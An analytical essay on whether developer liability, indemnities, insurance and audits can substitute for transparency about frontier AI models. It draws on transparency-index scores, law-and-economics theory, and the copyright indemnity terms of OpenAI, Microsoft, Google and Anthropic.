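# Can liability and indemnity substitute for transparency about frontier AI models?

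## What can outsiders see of a frontier model, and what would payment replace?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the autumn of 2026. Its developer usually sells use of the model over the internet. Customers send text or images and receive the model's output, while the model stays on machines the developer controls. Transparency here means that people outside the developer have access to the model's training data, its weights or the results of its evaluations. Leading developers publish little about training data, mostly keep the weights to themselves, and choose which evaluation results to release.

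One response to this secrecy is to demand more openness. Another is to accept the secrecy but make the developer pay, by law or contract, when a model does harm, so that the party able to inspect the model also bears the cost of whatever it overlooks. A third is to let an independent auditor inspect the model and have everyone else rely on the auditor's word. Whether payment or an audit can replace access depends on what people wanted the access for.

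### Training data, weights and evaluations

Training data is the material from which a model learns: web pages, licensed books and articles, users' conversations, text by paid workers, and the output of other models. Someone able to search it could check whether it contains a particular novel, a patient's records, or the questions from a test on which the model later did well. If it contains the test questions, the score means less. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that without this knowledge, rightsholders cannot verify that companies respect their wishes, and privacy watchdogs cannot tell whether a model learned from sensitive data. They say developers grew secretive to gain a competitive edge and avoid liability.

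The liability is real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one copyright suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Google also gave Wan, Klyman and colleagues a security reason for not disclosing its data sources. An attacker who knows where a developer collects its data could plant corrupted material there, which is known as data poisoning.

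The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A person with a copy can run the model unobserved, test it with the developer's filters switched off, retrain it to find out what it could be made to do, and study its internal computations. Nobody can simply read a model's behaviour off the numbers, so outsiders need to do this kind of work to learn about it. The weights are also the developer's product. A rival with a copy avoids the cost of training, and the developer cannot recall a copy once it is out. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that malicious users with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

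Some developers publish their models' weights. On one widely used ranking, the top four models in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But publishing weights does not disclose the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

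An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be a set of mathematics problems, a simulated break-in to a computer network, or a long attempt to persuade the model to help with a weapon. An injured person's lawyer would want the results because they show what the developer knew about a danger and when. Developers publish many of these results in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalogue, covers 28 of them from nine developers between April 2025 and September 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words. Readers cannot see which tests the developer ran but left out. Wan and colleagues suggest that these gaps exist because good capability results help to sell a model, whereas published risk results could invite lawsuits from the people those risks harm. This is a problem for anyone who hopes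 to rely on liability, because the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to withhold risk results.

### How much developers disclose

The best available measure of what outsiders can see is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. For the latest edition, from December 2025, the team scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model. Of these, 34 cover how the model was made (data, computing power, cost), 30 cover the model itself, including its evaluations, and 36 cover its use after release. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

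The average was 41 out of 100. The table gives the total scores for seven of the thirteen companies and the share of points each earned on four topics. "Data properties" includes the size and languages of the training data.

| Developer (model) | Total | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities | Risks | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 95 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | Yes |
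| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 46 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | No |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 41 | 33% | 0% | 25% | 20% | No |
| OpenAI (o3) | 35 | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% | No |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 32 | 17% | 20% | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 31 | 33% | 20% | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 14 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | No |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 31% | 15% | 40% | 32% | 5 of 13 |

Companies seem to disclose more about their evaluations than about their data, but most don't disclose enough for an outsider to check the results. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

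IBM's score does not quite prove that opacity is largely a choice, though Wan and colleagues read it that way because IBM answered every question about how it made its model. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know where the data came from. A company that has spent far more on a model near the top of the rankings has more to lose by explaining how it made the model.

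The average had been 58 in 2024, but that fall also needs discounting, because the team replaced or rewrote most of the questions and made several stricter. Only nine stayed the same. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, and a year later neither did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

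All these scores describe models from the first half of 2025, which their makers have since replaced. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of openness in September 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replied that they could start immediately by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model. Developers also publish little about the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

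### Who could receive access

The index mostly measures what a company discloses publicly. A developer could share a lot of information confidentially with a regulator or a large customer and still score very few points, so a low score does not prove that no outsider has seen the information.

Among outsiders, regulators have recently gained the most access. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI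 and Anthropic about safety incidents. A regulator can act on such answers without publishing them.

Business customers have bargaining power and a reason to use it, because a firm that builds a product on a model takes on the model's risks. The four developers in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on how they made their models. An insurer would want enough information to estimate how often a model will cause losses and how large they will be. An auditor might see more than customers or insurers but publish only a conclusion. A court sees evidence last, after someone has been harmed and has sued. A judge can then order the developer to hand over documents.

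The reasons for secrecy are stronger for some of these readers than for others. Trade secrets and the fear of misuse are serious objections to publishing weights or data on the internet, but much weaker objections to showing them to a few people bound to confidentiality. Legal exposure, by contrast, makes a developer most reluctant to show material to a court, or to anyone through whom it might reach one.

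### Liability, indemnity, insurance and attestation

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a frontier model to answer customers' questions. A man takes two medicines together after getting a wrong answer that the combination is safe. He spends a month in hospital and sues the pharmacy for $2 million.

The pharmacy is liable if the law makes it pay. Under a negligence rule, the man must show that the pharmacy took too little care and that this caused his injury. Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A court might similarly ask how much it would have cost the pharmacy to test the model on a list of known drug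 interactions. Under strict liability, the man must still show that the pharmacy's service caused the harm, but it does not matter how careful the pharmacy was.

The pharmacy's contract with the developer may contain an indemnity, a promise by the developer to bear the pharmacy's losses from specified claims. If the indemnity covers this claim, the developer bears the $2 million loss instead of the pharmacy. The loss is just as large and still falls on one company. The injured man benefits only if the pharmacy could not have paid him and the developer can.

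Insurance spreads the loss instead. Suppose a thousand pharmacy firms each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a claim every year. An insurer charges each firm a premium of $2,500. It collects $2.5 million, pays out $2 million in an average year and keeps the rest for its costs and profit. Each firm pays a modest, certain amount to avoid a small chance of a crippling bill. The arithmetic assumes that claims arrive separately, but if all thousand firms relied on the same faulty model, many claims might arrive together.

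The insurance policy also determines how much of the loss shifts to the insurer. If the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $1 million, the pharmacy must pay the other million itself. If the policy has an exclusion for AI-generated advice, meaning that it doesn't cover losses from such advice, the pharmacy must pay the full amount. A pharmacy with generous cover also has less reason to pay a pharmacist to check the model's answers. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard, and an indemnity can produce it as easily as an insurance policy.

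An attestation is a statement by an independent party that it has checked a claim, such as the developer's claim that its model misses fewer than one dangerous drug interaction in ten thousand. The pharmacy learns the verdict without seeing the tests, and no money changes hands. Attestation can also be exchanged for reduced liability. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would certify developers, who would then gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

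### Five jobs, and which of them money can do

Transparency serves at least five purposes. It gives developers a reason to take care, helps victims prove their case and so get compensated, lets buyers choose between models, lets others learn from failures, and allows someone to act before harm occurs. Payment can compensate victims, encourage developers to take care, and reduce how much buyers need to investigate, but it cannot explain a failure and it comes after the harm.

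Payment works best for compensating injured people, since transparency alone doesn't cover their losses. But transparency can provide the evidence they need to make a claim. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* listed redress for harm among the reasons consumers need transparency, and Kierans and colleagues argue that opacity makes it hard to establish liability. A person injured because of a model's answer may need the developer's test results to show that someone knew of the fault. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the answer caused their injury.

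Both liability payments and outside scrutiny can encourage developers to take care. A developer that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate, even if nobody is watching. That incentive weakens when the developer is judgment-proof (has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe) or when an insurer pays in its place.

It is less clear that payment can replace the information a buyer needs to choose a model. A pharmacy with a full indemnity against claims over drug advice has less financial reason to worry about how often the model errs. But it still does not know which of two models gives better advice, and its customers would rather get correct advice than have a good legal claim over bad advice.

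A payment is almost useless for learning from a failure. Other pharmacies using the same model need to know what went wrong, and so do rival developers whose models may share the fault. They can learn from a payment at most that something went wrong, and they may not learn even that if the parties settle out of court and agree to keep the terms private.

A payment also cannot stop a release. A regulator who sees before launch that a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen can intervene, and damages paid afterwards cannot replace that. The prospect of paying damages might be enough to make the developer hold the model back, but that decision would rest on the developer's own estimate of the danger, which outsiders cannot assess without access.

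## When can a promise to pay replace information, in theory?

The argument for trusting the developer's own estimate of the danger is that nobody has a better one. The developer trained the model, ran the tests and knows which tests it skipped. If it must pay for all the harm its model does, it will keep adding precautions as long as each one costs less than the harm it prevents. An outsider with full access would want the same precautions, so in theory outsiders do not need to look inside the model.

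Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, economists worked out when a promise to pay can replace information, with used cars, boxes of apples and nuclear power plants in mind. Some studied whether a seller's guarantee could replace a buyer's knowledge of the product, and others whether the threat of a lawsuit could replace safety inspections in protecting strangers a firm might injure. Their proofs rest on assumptions that a frontier developer only partly meets.

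### Guarantees in place of knowledge

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that buyers' ignorance of quality can prevent any trade. In the paper's main example, put in dollars, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car should therefore change hands, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all must have the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell.

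Akerlof's list of institutions that counter the problem begins with guarantees and also includes brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer, who cannot judge the car, to the seller, who can.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether even a monopolist could mislead buyers who would never deal with it again. Suppose a fact is easy to prove, such as the number of apples in a box, and the seller cannot lie about it but may leave the box unlabelled. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples in the box would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six" contains exactly six. The seller may as well state the exact number, so no disclosure law is necessary.

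If this held for AI, frontier developers would publish all their risk results unprompted, but they don't. Grossman's proof assumes that disclosure is free, and Grossman warned that it fails otherwise. Publishing results may help a developer's rivals, so even a developer with good results has some reason to stay silent, and buyers cannot conclude from silence that the results are bad. Grossman also thought compulsory disclosure could backfire, because firms afraid of lawsuits over omissions would bury the useful facts under everything else. But Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law seems useful when buyers have no idea what to ask, as is true of many buyers of frontier models.

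Other facts are too expensive to prove. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down. Grossman showed that a warranty against breakdown can then replace proof. With a full warranty, the buyer is equally well off whether or not the car breaks down, and so does not need to know how likely that is. If a seller offers less than full cover, a rational buyer will wonder what the seller stands to gain. Michael Spence had reached a related result in 1977 for markets with many sellers. As Grossman summarises it, better firms offer larger warranties, and buyers who know this can judge a firm by its warranty.

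Suppose two vendors sell AI systems that run company payrolls. One vendor's system fails on 1% of contracts and the other's on 10%, and each failure costs the customer $1 million. Customers cannot tell which system is more reliable, but they will pay $50,000 more for a contract with an indemnity.

| Per contract | Safer vendor (1%) | Riskier vendor (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a full indemnity | $10,000 | $100,000 |
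| Result at a $50,000 premium | Gains $40,000 | Loses $50,000 |
| Expected cost if capped at $100,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Result at a $50,000 premium | Gains $49,000 | Gains $40,000 |

Only the safer vendor gains by offering the full indemnity, so customers can infer from the offer which vendor is safer without seeing any test results. With the cap, both vendors gain from making the offer, so customers learn nothing from it. The safer vendor could still set itself apart by charging less than $10,000 extra, which is too little to make the offer worthwhile for the riskier one. But its system saves customers $90,000 in expected losses compared with its rival's, so it would be giving most of that value away.

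A vendor's assets can cap what it pays even if the contract doesn't. A vendor with only $100,000 in assets can promise to pay $1 million and still lose no more than $100,000. Vendors also pay less when customers with losses never claim, a problem that Golding (1982) took up in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*. If only one in ten customers with a loss claims, the full indemnity costs the two vendors $1,000 and $10,000.

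Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common. Doctors do not usually insure their patients' health, and sellers of burglar alarms do not insure against theft. Moral hazard is one possible explanation, since a buyer insured against theft might not bother to set the alarm. Grossman doubted that this was the whole answer, because insurance companies cover theft anyway. Moral hazard matters a great deal for AI, though, because the customer chooses the task, writes the instructions and decides whether an employee checks the output. Even a vendor with an excellent model therefore has reason to limit its indemnity, so a limited indemnity is weak evidence that a model is bad.

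### Liability in place of inspection

A guarantee protects only the people who receive it. Most of the people a frontier model might hurt have no contract with its developer, so the law has to supply the incentive to avoid harm, either by making firms pay for harm afterwards or by setting safety rules in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which works better: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

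Firms usually know more about their own operations than regulators do, which favours liability. Liability is also often cheaper to run. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that it incurs costs only when someone suffers harm, whereas regulators must also check firms that never have an accident. That saving is smaller for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to check. The case for regulation is stronger when firms lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, or might escape a lawsuit. Shavell argued in 1984 that the law broadly follows this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

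Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put these considerations into algebra. A firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A firm that always pays in full for its accidents faces exactly this sum as its own cost, so it chooses the right amount of care with nobody watching. But if the firm has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, it will instead minimise:

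x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The two sums match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay for all the harm. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

The regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone is best only when a lawsuit is certain and every firm can pay. When the threat of damages is very weak, regulation alone does as well as the two together. In between, a combination is best, and the regulator can set a lower standard because liability makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. So even the standard theory usually supports adding liability to regulation, and supports replacing regulation with liability only in a special case. Shavell did not model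 disclosure, but access would reduce the regulator's ignorance, since a regulator that can examine a particular AI model need not treat it as average.

The case for doing without access also depends on strict liability. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm. Under a negligence rule, it must also determine how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took, so it would need much of the information that payment was supposed to make unnecessary. It also cannot take account of precautions it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. How hard a developer looked for dangerous behaviour before a release could be equally difficult to establish.

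Robinette reports an objection to strict liability from the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if AI companies also insure against the same injuries, the public pays for that cover twice, the second time through higher prices. The extra cost could exceed the gain in safety.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that because courts make errors, unpredictable verdicts can deter firms from useful work. Society may then do better to find out beforehand how risky firms are, set standards on that basis, and reduce or remove liability for firms that comply. In their scheme, information gathered early replaces some of the liability.

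### When the payer runs out of money

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined what happens when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on running it safely. It would also have little reason to buy full insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. For the person with $30,000, that share would be 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy.

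Suppose a developer can buy a safety measure for $100 million that cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure prevents $250 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, a developer that would pay for all the harm buys the measure, because it saves $250 million in expected damages. A developer with only $10 billion doesn't buy it, because it can lose no more than $10 billion and so saves only $50 million. The measure pays for itself only if the developer has at least $20 billion.

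A negligence rule reduces this problem. A developer that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence, so buying the measure removes its whole liability. Under strict liability, the measure only halves the chance of having to pay. With $12 billion in assets, the developer would save $60 million by buying the measure under strict liability, so it does not buy it. Under negligence it would save $120 million, so it does, provided a court would count the measure as part of proper care and could find out whether the developer had adopted it. Negligence therefore requires more information than strict liability.

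*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers making firms hold enough assets or insurance before they may take part in a dangerous activity. An asset requirement can keep out small firms whose work would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and to weaken it if they can't, so it works best when the insurer has access that others lack.

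The government could also tax expected harm. A developer that could never pay for $50 billion in harm could pay a $500 million tax on a 1% chance of causing it, and would buy the safety measure if that halved the tax. But the government would have to know the probability of harm with and without the measure before anything went wrong.

Weil (2024), who favours making liability the centrepiece of AI governance, offers a more inventive answer in *The limits of liability*. Courts could award punitive damages for smaller, affordable harms that came close to being disasters. If such a near miss were ten times as likely as the $50 billion disaster, a $5 billion award would have the same expected cost as full payment for the disaster. A developer with $10 billion could pay it, and would buy the measure if it also halved the chance of a near miss. Weil concedes that this fails for dangers that give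 no warning. A court would also have to judge how close the near miss came to something worse, which would probably require evidence from inside the developer.

### Does a frontier developer meet the conditions?

A promise to pay can replace information if five conditions hold: people notice the harm and can trace it to its cause, the payer has the money, the promise covers everyone harmed, money can make up for the loss, and the payer knows its own risk. A large developer comes fairly close to meeting all five conditions when its model makes an ordinary mistake in a customer's payroll. The customer notices, the loss is financial, and past failures give some idea of how often such mistakes will happen.

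Many other harms are hard to trace. Weil's examples include misinformation and election interference, which are unlikely to lead to a successful claim. Even a traceable harm may go uncompensated if the developer is abroad with few local assets, or if the responsible party is a government with legal immunity. In theory, higher damages can make up for missed lawsuits. Shavell's survey explains that if victims sue only half the time, a court can award twice the harm, but this works only if the developer can pay the larger sum.

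Courts can also handle some uncertainty about causes. Suppose 400 patients a year suffer a drug reaction, 300 of them would have suffered it anyway, and nobody can tell which 100 cases a chatbot caused. Making the developer pay a quarter of every patient's loss would give it the right incentive. But the court must know how many reactions the chatbot causes to set that share, and the developer's test results may be the best evidence.

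Whether the developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests that a leading developer can pay for large harms, but a disaster costing $50 billion or more would be much harder to pay for.

An indemnity also leaves out many victims. It may protect a pharmacy chain that uses the model, but it does nothing for the victims of a pathogen that another user made with the model's help. Liability law can in principle compensate these victims, but market pressure mostly can't protect them because they aren't customers who could take their business elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt others, and finds that market forces supplement liability much better when the victims are buyers.

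The prospect of having to pay can sometimes deter deaths and serious injuries, even though money cannot compensate for them. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so the sums for children and old people are low, and a developer that expects to pay only those sums will take too little care. Shavell proposes that the state collect a fine on top of the damages, large enough to reflect the full loss. But this works only if the developer can pay both, and it would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody to collect the fine.

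The hardest condition for a frontier developer to meet is knowing its own risk. The argument for substitution assumes that the developer knows more about this risk than anyone else, which is probably true, but the developer may still not know enough. Developers learn what a model does mostly by testing it, and tests cover a small part of what millions of users will try. Suppose a developer with ample money puts the chance of the $50 billion disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The developer expects the $100 million measure to save it only $25 million, so it rejects the measure even though it would have to pay for all the damage. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, expects such overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups.

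A guarantee is also an unreliable signal of quality when the seller doesn't know how often its product fails. A payroll vendor that fails on 10% of contracts but believes it fails on 1% will offer a full indemnity. Its customers will get their money back but will have picked the worse system.

Outsiders may also know things that the developer doesn't. Shavell extended the 1983 model to a case where each firm knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows a fact that affects the danger from all of them. For AI, that fact might be secret intelligence about how many groups are trying to make biological weapons. If firms underestimate the shared danger, they take even less care than their limited assets would lead them to take. If they overestimate it, this partly offsets the effect of their limited assets.

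Liability gives a developer some reason to learn about its risks, especially if courts make it pay for surprising harms as well as foreseeable ones. But a developer that pays for the research needed to do so gets only part of the benefit. Several developers can use the same safety technique at once, and Weil notes that such ideas are hard to keep secret. Suppose a $100 million research programme would save each of three developers $60 million in expected damages. Together they would save $180 million, but a developer that paid alone would lose $40 million, so each prefers to wait for another to fund the research, even if all three can pay for every harm they cause.

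A developer that kept its findings secret would leave its rivals' models as dangerous as before. Forcing it to publish them would make the other models safer but weaken its reason to do the research. Weil suggests paying for such research with prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy.

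## What do AI developers' indemnities promise their customers?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all promise, in some form, to defend business customers against rights holders who sue over a model's output, and to pay the judgment. Some developers also cover suits over the model's training data. If payment can replace transparency anywhere, it should do so for these claims, because the loss is financial and these companies can afford large bills.

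### How the promises began

In 2023 authors, artists and other copyright owners were suing AI companies over the works used in training and the material models produced. Businesses worried they might be sued too. On 7 September Microsoft (2023) announced that it would defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the built-in filters. Microsoft later extended the promise to customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

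Google followed in October with cover for both kinds of claim. Insurance Journal (2023) quoted a spokesperson who believed that Google was the first to offer both, and noted that the announcement did not mention Bard, Google's best-known chatbot. According to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity, But You Might Want to Note*, Google executives described one of the two, the training data cover, as an existing protection. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content* points out that OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield" before its terms contained all the legal details. Anthropic announced its indemnity near the end of the year. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* counts Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM among the companies that had already made similar promises.

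All these companies could afford the promise, so customers could learn little from it about whose training data was cleaner. It was probably affordable partly because rights holders have mostly sued the developers rather than their customers, leaving few claims for the indemnities to cover.

### What the four companies cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, cover claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. They expressly include claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. People who use the consumer version of Claude have a separate contract.

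OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give the output indemnity to customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, and of the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The indemnity does not extend to ChatGPT Business, though that version appears in the same part of the terms. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's general agreement with businesses also covers claims that the service itself infringes. That clause does not mention training data, so a customer sued over training would have to argue that the clause covers the claim.

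Microsoft covers claims over the output of its Copilots and of eligible OpenAI models on Azure. Google Cloud covers claims over output and training data. Its output coverage applies only when the customer is paying for a service on Google Cloud's list, which includes Gemini and the image and video models Imagen and Veo.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims over output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
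| Claims over training data | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Customer must use them | Customer must leave them on and sometimes add more | Customer must follow responsible-use practices | No separate condition |
| Output the customer has edited | No cover | No cover if the customer should know the edited text is likely to infringe | No cover | No cover so far as the claim arises from the edit |

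Indemnities often exclude new products. OpenAI excludes anything it labels as beta, Microsoft excludes early access previews, and Google covers only generally available versions of its models. A customer trying a new model may therefore have no indemnity when outsiders know least about the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not cap these indemnities, although they cap most other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Microsoft and Google attach their indemnities to a broader licensing or cloud agreement, which would contain any cap.

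Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock market listing, disclosed the company's uncapped indemnities to investors, as *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported. Investors have reason to care because thousands of customers use the same few models, so a ruling that one model's output infringes could bring many claims at once.

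### One claim, step by step

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an OpenAI model to write leaflets about common medicines. A medical publisher sues the chain for $400,000, alleging that one leaflet reproduces two pages of a handbook. Whether OpenAI pays depends mostly on what the chain's staff did.

Whether the indemnity applies depends on which product the chain used. It can apply if the chain generated the leaflet through the API, but not if an employee wrote it with a personal ChatGPT account. Coverage also depends on the type of claim. A copyright claim qualifies, but a complaint that the leaflet carries the publisher's trademark would not, because all four companies exclude trademark claims over output used in trade.

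OpenAI pays nothing if the chain's staff knew, or should have known, that the text was infringing or likely to infringe. Google also withdraws cover from a customer who uses the output after the rights holder has complained, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Access to the training data could weaken the chain's position, because a court might decide that staff who could look up the handbook in the data should have done so.

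Customers must also have used the safeguards to be covered. OpenAI refuses cover to customers who disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. Microsoft demands more from companies that build products on Azure's OpenAI models. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their product for copied material, keep a report of the results, and give Microsoft that report if they make a claim. Writing tools must also have two filters switched on, one for protected text and one for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

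These requirements can change. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, explains that Microsoft keeps them on a page separate from the main terms and usually allows six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service. A customer may need to keep old versions of the page to prove that it complied. Microsoft has agreed to bear a loss that the customer's conduct affects, and it evidently does not think a promise to be careful is enough, since it also wants test results.

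The next condition could defeat many ordinary claims. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. If an editor at the chain shortened the leaflet and put it into the company's template, this condition, read literally, would exclude the leaflet even if the two copied pages came straight from the model. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes, so the chain would have a much better case under that wording.

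The indemnity also depends on where the copied pages came from. If a pharmacist pasted the handbook into the prompt and asked for a simpler version, OpenAI owes the chain nothing unless the chain had the right to use the handbook that way. If the publisher also sued OpenAI, the chain might have to pay OpenAI's costs, because customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their own content.

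If the chain meets every condition, it must notify OpenAI promptly and let OpenAI control the defence. OpenAI can then settle without the chain's consent, as long as the settlement doesn't make the chain liable, take away any of its rights or require it to admit anything. This spares the chain from running a copyright trial, but it also lets OpenAI decide how hard to resist the publisher's requests for evidence about the training data, and whether to settle before a court orders any disclosure.

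### Losses that stay with the customer

Now suppose the leaflet is entirely original but wrong, and a patient who followed it wins $2 million from the chain. None of the four copyright indemnities covers that loss. If the chain had used Anthropic's model, it could try to recover the money by suing Anthropic, but Anthropic sells output "as is", without promising that it is accurate. It also requires customers to warn their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Even if the chain won, the cap would limit the award to a year's fees. If those fees were $60,000, the chain would recover at most 3% of its loss.

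Under Microsoft's terms, the chain could instead have to pay Microsoft. Microsoft defines "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. Advice about medicines seems to fit this definition. If the injured patient also sued Microsoft, the chain would have to pay any damages Microsoft owed and its legal costs, with no cap, even if the patient alleged that Microsoft had designed the service negligently. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists no amendment to this clause between June and mid-November.

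Microsoft's clause puts the cost of the model's failures on the chain. An argument for this is that the chain decides what to use the model for and can have a pharmacist read each leaflet before a patient does. But the chain cannot inspect the model, and the economic case for doing without transparency was that the party able to inspect it would bear that cost.

Customers also bear the cost of mistakes by agents. OpenAI makes them responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. If the chain's agent orders 50,000 packets of a medicine instead of 500, the chain has to resolve the mistake with the supplier. Microsoft likewise makes customers solely responsible for agents they build with its tools.

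Some contracts require customers to give developers broad indemnities. Anthropic's covers claims over a customer's inputs and over uses that break Anthropic's rules. The one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers any third-party claim related to an application the customer has built. If the chain built a chatbot and an injured patient sued OpenAI over the chatbot's advice, the chain could have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. The patient is not a party to these contracts and must rely on the general law of injury.

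### What the authors' case revealed

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic also went to people who were not party to these contracts. Three writers sued the company in August 2024 on behalf of themselves and others. Evidence in the case showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, from collections such as Library Genesis, and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training models on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use under American copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers.

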